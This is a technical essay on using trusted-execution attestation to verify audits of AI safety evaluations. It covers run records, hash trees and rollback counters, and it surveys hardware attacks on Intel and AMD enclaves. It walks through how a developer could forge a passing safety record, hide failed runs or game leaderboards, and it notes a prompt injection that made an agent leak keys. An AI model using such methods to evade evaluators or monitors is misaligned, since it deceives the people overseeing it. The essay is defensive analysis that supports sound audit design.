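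For the invented run, a 3% loss of throughput would add 37 seconds to the 20 minutes, while a 39% loss would extend the run to almost 33 minutes. A safety test with short answers might be closer to the 14.4% case, which would take about 23 minutes. Loading the weights would also take longer. Copying 140 gigabytes to one GPU would take 40 seconds at the 3.5 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured in one confidential test, compared with less than 3 seconds without protection.

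These differences affect the deadline the auditor sets to prevent a second attempt. If the auditor allowed 33 minutes for a server that could finish in 21, the developer would have time to repeat more than half the prompts. The advance speed test should therefore run in confidential mode. The deadline should also allow for attestation and the VM's start-up, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure.

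## From a quote to a run record

The developer's server could produce a valid quote before the first prompt arrived. The quote would identify the firmware, the evaluation program and the model's weights. But its measurements would be the same whether the developer then ran the auditor's 1,000 prompts, ran easier ones, or shut the machine down. A start-up quote doesn't cover prompts and answers because the program processes them after the platform has taken its measurements.

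To cover the computation as well, the evaluation program has to record what it did and have the hardware sign the record. As with anything in the report-data field, the auditor can rely on this record only after reading the source code of the program that wrote it.

### The fields of the record

For the invented run, the program could fill in a record of about 300 bytes, most of them SHA-256 hashes:

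| Field | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|
| Nonce and the program's public key | The nonce it issued and the key in the first quote |
| Combined hash of the eight GPU reports | The reports |
| Hashes of the weights and tokenizer | The values the developer declared before the run |
| Hash of the prompt file | Its own copy of the 1,000 prompts |
| Hash of the settings file | The agreed temperature, seed, maximum length and system prompt |
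| Run number and hash of the previous record | The previous record |
| Number of results and root of the results tree | The results file |
| Score | Its own count of the grades in the results file |

The run record has no field for the code because the quote already contains the code's measurements. The tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens the model reads, has its own hash because a different tokenizer could change the answers even with the same weights. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a prototype for attesting operations on language models, also hashes the tokenizer separately.

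In Bicakci's record for grant scoring, the program hashes the applicant's document and also the complete input to the model, including the system prompt and rubric. In the invented run, hashing the complete input would reveal a hidden instruction that the program had added to every prompt.

### A hash tree over 1,000 results

The record needs one short value that fixes all 1,000 results. A single hash of the results file would do this, but anyone who wanted to check one answer would then need the whole file, including prompts that the auditor wants to keep secret. A hash tree avoids the problem. The program first hashes each result:

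leaf_i = H(0 || i || salt_i || input_i || answer_i || grade_i)

Here, i is the result's position, input_i is everything the model received, and salt_i is 32 random bytes. The program then hashes the leaves in pairs, and continues pairing the outcomes until only the root is left:

parent = H(1 || left || right)

The leading 0 and 1 prevent anyone from presenting a parent as a leaf. The program should also record the length of each field, so that nobody can divide the same bytes into fields in two ways.

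With four results, the proof for the third would be the fourth leaf and the parent of the first two. A thousand results need ten levels, which hold 2^10 = 1,024 leaves, so the program fills the last 24 with a fixed value. To prove to a regulator that result 417 belongs to the record, the developer supplies the result and the neighbouring hash at each level. The regulator hashes the result, combines that hash with each neighbour in turn, and compares the outcome with the root. At 32 bytes each, the ten neighbouring hashes take up 320 bytes, while a list of all 1,000 result hashes would take up 32,000.

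The salts are necessary because many answers will be the same stock refusal. Without them, someone who suspected a prompt was in the test could hash it with the refusal and look for a match among the neighbouring leaves.

Whoever asks for the proofs should choose the positions, because a developer who chose them could reveal only harmless answers. A valid proof shows that the program recorded a particular answer and its grade, but the grade may still be wrong.

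### A signing key created inside the TEE

The evaluation program still holds the private key that it created inside the VM for the auditor's first challenge. During the run, the program can use it to sign messages of any length without requesting a quote each time. The run then ends as follows:

1. The program builds the tree and fills in the record.
2. It signs the record with its private key.
3. It puts H(nonce || record) in the report-data field and requests a final quote.
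4. It releases the record, results file and quote, and erases the private key.

The final quote covers all 1,000 results because the record contains the root. Bicakci's design relies on the signature alone. It uses a new key for each session, and a quote certifies that key.

The early quote also commits the developer to one VM. The auditor receives the public key at 14:00:03, before any answers exist, and should accept only a record signed with the matching private key. A developer who started ten servers with the same nonce would have to choose one server's key before knowing any of the scores.

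This works only if the program uses each key for a single run. Otherwise, the developer could repeat the evaluation under the accepted key and submit the best record. The program must also sign only messages that it generated, or the developer could use it to sign a false record.

### Four prototypes

Schnabl and colleagues also create a key pair inside the TEE, but the model's owner and the auditor use the public key to encrypt their files, after checking a quote that contains it. The TEE then runs the test code in a sandbox so that malicious code cannot interfere with the measurements.

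According to the text, the final quote links the model and test files to the result, but the published pseudocode gives the hardware only the hashes of those files. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, the host could publish a different score beside a valid quote. The protocols also leave out replay prevention, which Schnabl and colleagues say a real system would need.

In their design, a TEE can also compress the model before the evaluation and sign the hashes of the original and compressed files, which links the two. After the evaluation, a TEE that serves customers can link each answer to the audited model and its score. This would expose a developer who tested one model and released another.

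The signed link between the two versions does not show that they behave alike. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave and the full model scored 58.9% on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to precision and context size. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but in their figures that ratio applies to an unprotected CPU. In the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU.

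*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) describes a system that produces a quote for a single response instead of a whole test. A guardrail is a program that screens an AI agent's inputs and outputs, for example for unsafe content. A wrapper program containing the guardrail is measured, then loads the developer's private agent, so users can check the guardrail without seeing the agent. The wrapper puts a hash of the user's message and the response in the quote.

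On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the system added an average of 34% to response times. Each quote took about 98 milliseconds. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one, mainly because the enclave keeps an entire operating system in memory. Verification caught every simulated change to the guardrail's code, the quote and the response.

The guardrail's language model ran on an outside service, so the measurement covered the request but not the model that answered it. The quote doesn't measure the agent either, and a flaw in the wrapper might let the agent bypass the guardrail. A developer can also search the guardrail's open-source code for ways past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety. The developer could also generate several responses to one message and send the one it preferred with a valid quote.

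The prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues uses Intel TDX and one H100, the closest match to the invented server's hardware. Its evaluation record contains hashes of the model, tokenizer, test set and score, along with the GPU's evidence and a challenge from whoever requested the run.

If a dataset stays on the host's disk, the program hashes each item when reading it, much as dm-verity does with blocks. Training usually reads items in random order, so the program multiplies their hashes, which gives the same product in any order. Each hash also covers the item's index, so the host cannot swap items unnoticed.

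Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations, but reading from disk was much slower. Calculating statistics on a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332. Their threat model excludes physical attacks, including swapping GPUs, which the developer in the invented run could attempt.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) covers differentially private training on GPUs that cannot attest. This kind of training limits the influence of any one person's data by capping each example's contribution and adding random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might claim to add it but leave it out.

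In this design, an ordinary GPU does the heavy arithmetic, and an AMD confidential VM adds the noise and updates the model. After the GPU submits its result for a training step, the VM secretly decides at random whether to recompute that step, with a 10% chance of doing so. A trainer who falsified 50 steps would escape detection with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The two processors round numbers differently, so the VM has to tolerate small discrepancies. It keeps a running total of those it finds, which limits how much a trainer could change through many small falsifications.

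The checks increased training time by 4.4% to 14.9% on language-model tasks. Training entirely on the protected CPU took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as training on the unprotected GPU. The language models had fewer than half a billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about a 70-billion-parameter model. The GPU already had to wait for the checks with larger models in the experiment.

A trainer who falsified only ten steps would escape detection 35% of the time. Ge and colleagues accept this because the attacks they tried gained little from 50 or fewer falsified steps. But those attacks aimed to improve accuracy, and in the group's worst-case analysis, privacy loss could grow by a factor of hundreds if a trainer aimed every falsified step at the same person.

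### Runs that the auditor never sees

Even with records like these, the developer could repeat the evaluation and submit only the best run. Suppose the pass mark is 16 unsafe answers out of 1,000. A model that answers unsafely 2% of the time would pass by luck in roughly one run out of five. If each run has a 20% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of ten runs passes is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

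The chance would be 49% with three runs and 99% with twenty. The ten runs would take the hypothetical server 200 minutes in total, and each would have a valid record.

AI companies already select results this way on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite the example of Meta, which tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release.

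The 89% figure assumes independent runs. This is reasonable for repeated runs of one model with new random seeds, but different versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related versions required the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Selecting among related versions therefore gains less per attempt, but can still gain a lot.

An auditor who takes part in the run can prevent most of this selection with a nonce, a deadline and the key in the first quote. The program could also derive its random seed from the nonce, so repeating the run with the same nonce would give nearly the same answers. Small differences could remain because the results of GPU arithmetic can depend on how the server groups the prompts.

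These measures do not help when a developer runs its own evaluations and shows the records to an auditor later. Even with an auditor present, the developer could abandon a disappointing run and blame a power failure.

### Registration and run numbers

To register a run, the developer puts the hashes of the code, weights, prompts and settings in a public log before the run starts, along with the pass mark and the number of planned runs. The developer adds each record when the run ends. If readers treat a registered run without a record as a failure, the developer gains nothing by deleting a bad result. The developer also cannot relax the pass mark after seeing the score. Bicakci's public manifest fixes the model and rubric in advance but does not register individual runs.

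The developer can still rehearse without registering. Rehearsing does not improve its odds of passing by luck, because the registered run has the same 20% chance. But a developer that knows the prompts and has several versions of the model can rehearse with each version and register the one that scores best. Keeping the prompts secret removes most of this advantage.

A developer could also register ten runs as tests of ten different models. Changing one parameter in each copy would give every copy a different hash, so someone who searched the log for the released model's hash would find only one run. The log therefore needs to list runs by developer as well as by model.

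Run numbers let an auditor detect some omissions even without registration. The program gives each record the next number and includes the hash of the previous record. If the developer submits record 10, the auditor can ask for the other nine. The developer could not drop record 7 and renumber the rest, because record 8 contains the hash of record 7 and the program has signed both.

The run numbers must come from code that the auditor trusts. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can verify a log's completeness if an untrusted application can leave out entries. Each installation of the program also has its own numbering, so a developer with ten servers could start ten sequences and present the best result as run 1.

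### Counters and restored state

Between runs, the program has to store its latest run number on a disk that the host controls. Encryption and signatures do not prevent the host from restoring an old copy of the disk, because the old copy is also validly encrypted and signed. In a rollback attack, the developer saves the disk after run 4, lets run 5 finish with a bad score, restores the saved copy, and repeats run 5.

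Rollback is more powerful if the program saves its progress during a run. Suppose it saves after every 100 prompts and the developer can see each batch's score. At a 2% rate, a batch contains two unsafe answers on average. A developer who ran each batch five times and kept the best attempt would end up with about 6 unsafe answers in total. Keeping the best of five complete runs would leave about 15, for the same amount of computing.

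The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a hardware value that can only increase. When the program saves its state, it raises the counter, hashes the state together with the new value, and signs the hash. When it loads a saved state, it rejects the state if the value saved with it differs from the counter. Restoring an old disk then fails because the counter has since increased.

According to Burke and colleagues, early versions of SGX included such counters, but Intel TDX and AMD SEV do not. A confidential VM therefore needs a TPM, a hardware security module (a separate device that protects keys), or a counter service. A TPM that the developer's host emulates in software would not help, because the developer could restore its files too. The developer could also replace a physical TPM, so the record should identify the TPM used.

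Moving a VM to another server causes a similar problem, because the hardware counter stays on the old one. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes transferring the counter's value with an enclave and stopping the program if the new server does not load the value correctly.

To count abandoned runs, the program must increment the counter before the first prompt. It should also withhold all scores until the final record, since the developer could use earlier ones to decide whether to stop. Timing may still leak some information to the host, because refusals are usually shorter than full answers. The counter does not include runs on a second server with its own counter or runs outside any TEE.

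An auditor who stays online can replace the counter by keeping a list of started runs on their own computer, where the developer cannot restore an old copy. Alternatively, the evaluation could save no state, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design, where each user session starts with empty memory and no permanent storage. The developer could not then resume the evaluation from a favourable point, but the program would also have no record of earlier runs.

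Ge and colleagues' training system also depends on rollback protection. After catching a falsified step, the VM stops training and can store a flag that prevents it from certifying a later attempt. Without protected storage, the trainer could erase the flag and start again. A trainer that falsified 50 steps in each attempt would have an even chance of escaping detection at least once in about 135 attempts.

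*Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes between detecting a rollback and resisting one. A program that detects rollbacks never continues from old data but may lose its work, while one that resists them can also recover. Detection is enough for a 20-minute evaluation, which can start again under a new number, but a months-long training run would need to recover.

Training engineers also return to earlier checkpoints for legitimate reasons, such as a hardware fault. Burke and colleagues' system allows a rollback if a policy authorises it, and records the rollback in a log that the developer cannot change without detection. They tested the system on software releases but not on AI training. It added less than 5% to the time for complex builds.

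### False inputs from outside the TEE

The evaluation program can record only what reaches it. If the auditor encrypts its prompts for the program, the developer cannot replace them unnoticed. But a test may use inputs that the auditor did not supply. If the test involves an AI agent that browses the web, for instance, the developer could serve it altered pages that give it no opportunity to misbehave, and the record would contain the correct hashes of those altered pages.

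An outside grading service creates a similar problem. The program can check the service's certificate to confirm which service replied, but the certificate doesn't show which model produced the grade. A receipt signed by the service would record its answer, but the auditor would still have to trust the service.

Some inputs also change before they enter the TEE. Bicakci's design removes hidden text from grant applications outside the TEE, because applicants might use hidden text to give the model instructions. It keeps hashes of the original and cleaned versions. Someone with the original document can repeat the cleaning and check that the result matches the second hash. If the developer converted the auditor's prompts into another format before the run, the auditor could check the conversion in the same way.

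### A sound record of an uninformative test

Even if the record passes every check and the developer has hidden no runs, the score of 12 unsafe answers out of 1,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.1% for the model's rate of unsafe answers, so the true rate could still be 2%. Yang and Chen found the same weakness on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where 391 of 394 differences between neighbouring models were too small to show that one was better, even before any correction for hidden versions.

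The grading program may also miss unsafe answers. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the guardrail model Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content. A grader with the same miss rate and no false alarms would count 12 unsafe answers when there were about 22.

A developer who had trained the model on the test prompts could also get a good score without making the model safer in general, and the hashes and signatures would still be correct. The auditor can reduce this risk by writing new prompts, and can reduce the statistical uncertainty by using more of them. Using about 4,000 prompts would halve the width of the confidence interval but lengthen the run from 20 minutes to 80.

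## Who holds the signing keys and what they could forge

In the invented run, the evaluation program's own key signs the run record, and an attestation key signs the quotes. Anyone who could use both keys without running the evaluation program could sign evidence of a run that never happened.

Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEEs separate three roles: a cloud provider runs the chip, a processor vendor secures it, and a customer controls the data. In the invented run, the developer runs the chip and controls the data, so only the vendor is independent. The key the vendor certified is inside the developer's server.

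### Five custody arrangements

| Where the signing key is | Who could forge a record | Whom the relying party must trust |
|---|---|---|
| In the operator's software or hardware keystore | The operator, and anyone who copies a key kept in software | The operator |
| Inside a TEE, where measured code created it | Anyone who can extract the key or forge the quote that vouches for it | The chip vendor and whoever reviewed the code |
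| In a chip that the operator owns and an outside vendor certifies | An operator who can extract the key or make the chip sign a false measurement | The vendor's design, and the operator not to attack the chip |
| With a provider that signs for its own platform | The provider | The provider's staff, software and buildings |
| With the chip vendor, as its root key | The vendor, and anyone who steals the root key | The vendor |

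A key stored in ordinary software is exposed to outsiders as well as to its owner. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes how instructions hidden in an email made OpenClaw, an AI-agent framework, leak private keys in under five minutes. The paper recommends a hardware keystore, a device that creates the key and signs on request but never releases the key.

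This prevents theft, but the device signs any request that arrives through a valid session. Sambrook and Sovio add several checks, including one that refuses any document whose hash the operator did not register beforehand. In tests on three AI models that followed malicious instructions, the checks reduced successful attacks from 18.1% to zero. If nobody has registered a hash, the system asks a person to approve the request.

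These checks protect an honest operator from a manipulated agent. But in the invented run, the developer itself would register the hash or approve the request, so it could have the keystore sign a false score. The auditor could not register the hash instead, because nobody knows the hash of the results before the run. The signature would still make the developer accountable for a false statement.

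A key created inside a TEE is harder for the developer to reach, but it can be stolen without compromising the chip's own key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted signing keys from software running in an AMD confidential VM in *TEE.fail*. A developer who did this could send the auditor a genuine first quote, take the program's private key, and sign a false record with it. The record would pass in Bicakci's design, which relies on that signature alone. In the invented run, the final quote also contains a hash of the record. The program's key cannot sign a quote, so stealing that key alone would not be enough to forge the record.

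The chip vendor has the most power. With its root key, it could certify a key that was never inside a chip, and every verifier that trusts the root would accept quotes signed with that key. It could also sign malicious firmware. In most disputes between a developer and an auditor, the vendor has no reason to do either. Its power matters more if two governments use attestation to check each other's AI work and the vendor is subject to the laws of one of them.

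*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the secret material behind every chip's keys, and that the US government could demand it through a national security letter, which prohibits the recipient from disclosing the demand. The essay labels this as speculation. The laws behind these letters cover certain customer and transaction records, so a letter alone probably could not compel a company to release signing keys.

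### Providers that sign for their own platforms

A developer could avoid holding the keys by renting machines from a cloud provider. The auditor would then want attestation that the approved software ran and that the machine was in the provider's building. A TDX or SEV-SNP quote covers only the software. The Ritual essay compares how three large providers handle attestation of the machine's location.

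| Platform | What the provider signs | Main limitation, according to the essay |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | One document with the software measurements, under Amazon's root key | No protection against an Amazon insider with physical access |
| Google confidential VMs | Reference measurements for the firmware | Nothing in a TDX or SEV-SNP quote shows that the machine is Google's |
| Google Confidential Space | A token that describes a container and its environment | Customers can run only containers |
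| Azure confidential VMs | A certificate chain for an emulated TPM, under Microsoft's root key | The hardware measures Microsoft's intermediate software, not the customer's operating system |

Amazon's arrangement is the easiest to check because one signature covers both the software and the platform. The auditor has to trust Amazon for both, as in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype.

Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs but not the source code, so an auditor can confirm which firmware file a machine started but can't rebuild that file from source. Anyone can also run the file elsewhere. According to one essay, a machine in a basement could produce a TDX quote that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie its quotes to its machines.

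Microsoft's certificate chain shows that a VM is running in Azure. Microsoft has published the source code of the software that runs between the hardware and the customer's VM, but customers cannot confirm that the running version matches it. The essay concludes that customers of all three companies currently have to trust the operator.

Apple itself designs the chips, runs the servers and certifies the servers' keys for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for a phone. To help outsiders detect substituted software, Apple publishes the server software for inspection, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log. The log makes it harder for Apple to run secret software, but users still rely on Apple's hardware and certification to show that a server is running the published software.

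For the invented run, a cloud provider would be a useful witness because the developer would have neither physical access to the hardware nor the provider's signing key. But the auditor would have to check whether the provider had a stake in the result. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A company that evaluated its own model on its own cloud and signed the result would be in the same position as an operator who holds the private key.

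### Forging the invented run

Suppose the developer has extracted an attestation key from an Intel server. Its model gives 40 unsafe answers to the 1,000 prompts, and it wants a record that shows 12. The exchange with the auditor would go as follows:

1. The auditor sends its nonce at 14:00:00.
2. On an ordinary computer, the developer creates a key pair and copies the approved measurements from an old quote. It puts the hash of the nonce, its public key and the GPU reports in the report-data field, then signs the new quote with the extracted key.
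3. The quote passes, so the auditor encrypts the prompts with the developer's public key. The developer decrypts them, runs them on an unprotected server, and replaces 28 of the unsafe answers with refusals.
4. The developer builds the results tree, enters a score of 12 in the record, and signs the record with its private key. It then signs a final quote that contains the record's hash.

The nonce rules out a quote made in March, but not a false quote made that afternoon, because it arrives before the developer signs. The deadline does not help much, because replacing answers is much faster than repeating the run. Building the results tree takes about 2,000 hashes, which a computer can calculate in a fraction of a second.

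The record would pass all six verification steps. The format is right, the signatures chain to Intel's root key, and Intel has no reason to revoke the certificate because it does not know the key has leaked. The security version is current, the debug flag is off, and the copied measurements match the reference values and the old event log. The report data matches because the developer calculated it from the false record.

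The developer can also read every prompt and reuse it for training, because the forged quote certifies a key that the developer made.

A key-holder still cannot fake everything in the record:

| Part of the record | What the key-holder cannot do | What it could still misstate |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce or beacon value | Produce the quote before the value existed | What happened afterwards |
| Entry in a public log | Insert the record at an earlier date | Whether the record was true |
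| Hash of the declared weights | Find other weights with the same hash | Whether the run used the declared weights |
| Prompts | Change them unnoticed, since the auditor has a copy | Whether the model also received a hidden instruction |
| Grades | Alter them unnoticed, if the auditor grades the answers again | The answers themselves |
| GPU reports | Create Nvidia's signatures | Whether those GPUs ran the model |
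| Chip certificate | Pose as a chip whose key it does not hold | What software that chip was running |

The developer could meet the requirement for GPU reports by attaching genuine ones from GPUs elsewhere, as Chuang and colleagues did. It would need access to eight GPUs in confidential mode to produce the reports, but could run the model on unprotected GPUs.

The developer would struggle most to write believable answers. If the auditor later gave the released model the same prompts and got 40 unsafe answers, the forged record would look suspicious. The developer could reduce this risk by generating the replacements with a version of the model that refuses more often.

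### Why one leaked key is enough

A verifier that accepts any certified chip has to trust every certified chip. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, points out that each Intel platform has its own key, so one leak compromises only one processor's identity. But the verifier cannot tell whether a given quote was signed with a compromised key, so one successful attack can undermine attestation wherever verifiers accept that processor.

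Suppose a verifier accepts 100,000 chips, and each has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of having leaked its key. The probability that at least one key has leaked is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.63

If the verifier accepted only one named chip, the risk would fall back to 1 in 100,000. This calculation works for a cloud customer worried about strangers but not for the auditor, because the developer would choose which chip to attack and could choose its own.

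Accepting any certified chip also makes the forgery easier to hide. The developer could buy a second server, extract its key, and leave the evaluation server untouched in case the auditor inspected it. It could also buy a key from someone else and would then need no laboratory skills. The auditor could detect the second server from the quote's platform identifier or certificate only if they knew which one to expect.

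A vendor that learned a key had leaked could revoke the key's certificate, and requiring a higher security version could also retire the key. But if the weakness were in the hardware, the developer could update the server and extract the new key.

### Five published attacks

To forge a run record, the developer needs either a signing key or a chip that will sign a false measurement. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published five attacks that provided one or the other. SecurityWeek attributes WireTap to Georgia Tech and Purdue University, whose researchers also worked on TEE.fail. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde at ETH Zurich, describes a flaw in AMD's SEV-SNP, and XCA's *Mior* (2026), from the same university, presents a related one. *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), describes the fifth attack.

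Two of the attacks require control of the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) and the server's start-up firmware, both of which the developer already controls.

| Attack | Published | Access needed | Reported cost | Result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 30 September 2025 | Physical access to an Intel server with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted key and forged SGX quotes | Intel: out of scope, no CVE planned |
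| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Extracted key and forged SGX and TDX quotes; software keys taken from an AMD confidential VM | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Fabricked | 14 April 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware | None given | False AMD quotes | AMD: firmware fixes from November 2025 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Under $200 | Forged TDX quotes; more limited effect on AMD | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |
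| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, and a PCIe device such as a graphics card | None given | False AMD quotes; access to a VM's memory | AMD: firmware dated August, further firmware planned for December |

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the WireTap researchers extracted the key from a machine "in fully trusted status", so an auditor could not count on a missing update to make a verifier suspicious. According to the Ritual essay, the extraction took less than 45 minutes, and the researchers used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and receive a secret shared by its members.

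TEE.fail showed that the problem also affects newer memory and TDX, which the developer might use for the invented run. The essay gives a time of about 15 minutes. The researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. They could have used the measurements of the approved evaluation software instead.

Chuang and colleagues obtained the provisioning certification key, which is one level above the attestation key in Intel's chain, so they could certify their own attestation keys. The auditor's check on the quoting enclave would not detect a developer doing the same, because a developer with such a key could sign a report containing the measurement Intel publishes for that enclave.

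The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers used DDRop to alter the launch measurement of a VM on an up-to-date TDX system, so a VM under the attacker's control could pass as a trusted one. The attack did not need to extract a key, because genuine Intel hardware could sign the false measurement with its genuine key. Naming the chip in advance would not help the auditor, because the quote would come from that chip.

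TDX has an optional mode that protects memory integrity more strongly. The researchers demonstrated reading a VM's memory and turning on debug mode only in TDX's default mode. The Hacker News does not report the same limit for the forged measurement, so the auditor should not treat the stronger mode as a complete defence.

### Flaws that updates repair

Fabricked and Mior fall within AMD's threat model, which treats the host's start-up firmware as untrusted. AMD accepts responsibility for such flaws and releases fixes.

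Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), fixes for its EPYC server processors followed between 26 November and 15 December, four to five months before AMD made the flaw public. AMD rated its severity 5.9 out of 10, taking into account that an attacker needs administrator privileges.

AMD also lists the minimum security version a verifier should require for each processor series. For the EPYC 9005 series, the SNP firmware component must be at least 5. The signing key depends on the security version, so a server still on version 4 could not use Fabricked to produce a valid quote that claimed version 5. For an earlier microcode flaw that Google reported, AMD similarly lets a VM confirm from its quote that the fix is active.

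Mior is a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked does not repair. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that the attack on a VM's memory had worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious VM's quotes contained the measurement of a harmless one. The researchers used a single EPYC 9135 processor. They consider two earlier generations potentially affected but did not test them.

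AMD had delivered only part of the Mior fixes when that report came out on 13 November. It listed new SEV firmware dated 12 August and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in December. Customers have to get the final update from their server maker, so it may reach them after December. The developer in the invented run would then have to install it, and a developer that wanted to forge a record would have a reason to delay doing so.

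An auditor who receives a quote from an affected AMD server should therefore ask for both parts of the fix AMD lists, not just the August firmware, and for a value in the quote that shows both are active. If the server maker has not released the platform firmware, the auditor could postpone the evaluation.

Skyfall, published in the same week, lets a malicious hypervisor read secrets from a confidential VM but does not let it forge quotes. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM. If a similar attack exposed the evaluation program's private key, the developer could sign messages as that program but would still need another way to forge the final quote. AMD dated its microcode update for Skyfall 12 August and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in November.

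### Physical attacks and the vendors' case

Intel and AMD treat WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop differently from other attacks because all three require physical access. Intel has said since 2021 that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and does not protect data integrity or prevent replay of old data. After the TEE.fail attack, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks were out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no mitigations.

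Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness partly to Intel's decision to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte when it moved SGX to servers. The hypothetical model's weights need 140 gigabytes, about 280 times what the older design supported. The vendors have a reasonable case, since server buyers wanted the extra capacity and normally keep their machines in guarded buildings.

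Those buildings are well protected. The Ritual essay describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider would struggle to attach a device to a server there, and an insider would probably need help from colleagues, who might report the attack. Intel therefore advises relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected.

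The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's attestation before leaving for Apple. She calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model. She argues that confidential computing instead makes it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data. She thinks a large provider would not order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business.

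Chuang and colleagues reply that many applications use TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator. Their example is BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, which uses TDX to assure users that its operators are not cheating. The researchers showed how a malicious operator could extract secrets and profit from users' transactions without detection. Putting physical attacks out of scope does not help those users, because the operator has physical access to the machine.

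Such attacks also do not require an expensive laboratory. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, and the DDRop team later reduced the cost to under $200. These figures exclude the server and the researchers' time, but neither would be a serious obstacle for a company that trains 70-billion-parameter models. The DDRop team said it was releasing its designs and code, which should also reduce the skill needed.

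The vendors do not promise that their products stop these attacks, but, as the researchers point out, some customers rely on them as if they did. The auditor in the invented run would be one of those customers, because the developer has the kind of access that Intel and AMD exclude from the protection they promise.

Intel suggests that platform owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. A cloud customer could use this to confirm that a trusted provider guards the machine, but the auditor would learn only that the developer guards it. Lists of approved chips and site inspections could help the auditor only if someone other than the developer controlled them.

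Glaze's point about whistleblowers applies to some extent even when the hardware is in the developer's own building, since several employees might know about a forged record and one of them could report it. But the developer has more reason to forge a record than a cloud provider, which would risk its business with thousands of customers for little gain. A single false record might let the developer make a valuable release.

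The boundary between the two kinds of flaw also depends on vendors' choices. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that might let someone run their own code on the security processor, which signs AMD's quotes. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model but fixed it anyway, and a bit in the quote shows whether the fix is present. The weakness behind WireTap and TEE.fail is harder to fix. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could change the memory encryption. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* likewise reports that a simple software patch is not feasible for DDRop.

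### Records signed before a disclosure

Suppose the run took place on 14 September 2026 on an AMD server with an affected processor, and the quote passed every check that day. Two months later, the auditor learns about Mior. The signature is still mathematically valid, but the auditor now knows that the developer could have produced the same quote with different software.

Someone could exploit a flaw well before researchers publish it. AMD and the ETH Zurich researchers knew of Fabricked about eight months before the public did, and others may have found it independently.

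How far a disclosure affects an old record depends on the type of flaw and who had the machine:

| Situation | Standing of the old record |
|---|---|
| An update fixes the flaw, and the quote shows the fixed version | This flaw gives no new reason to doubt it |
| An update fixes the flaw, but the quote shows an older version | The operator could have forged it if it knew of the flaw |
| A physical attack has no fix, and the operator had the machine | The operator could have forged it, even with every update installed |
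| A physical attack has no fix, but an independent provider had the machine | It depends on the provider's staff and physical security |
| A signing key has leaked, and a public log contains the record from before the leak | The leak does not affect it, if the date of the leak is certain |
| A signing key has leaked, and nobody logged the record | Anyone with the key could have made it after the leak |

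The last row applies even if the quote contains an old nonce. A developer that extracted a key in November could sign a quote containing the auditor's nonce from September and claim to have found a lost record. A public log entry for the quote, made in September, would rule out this forgery.

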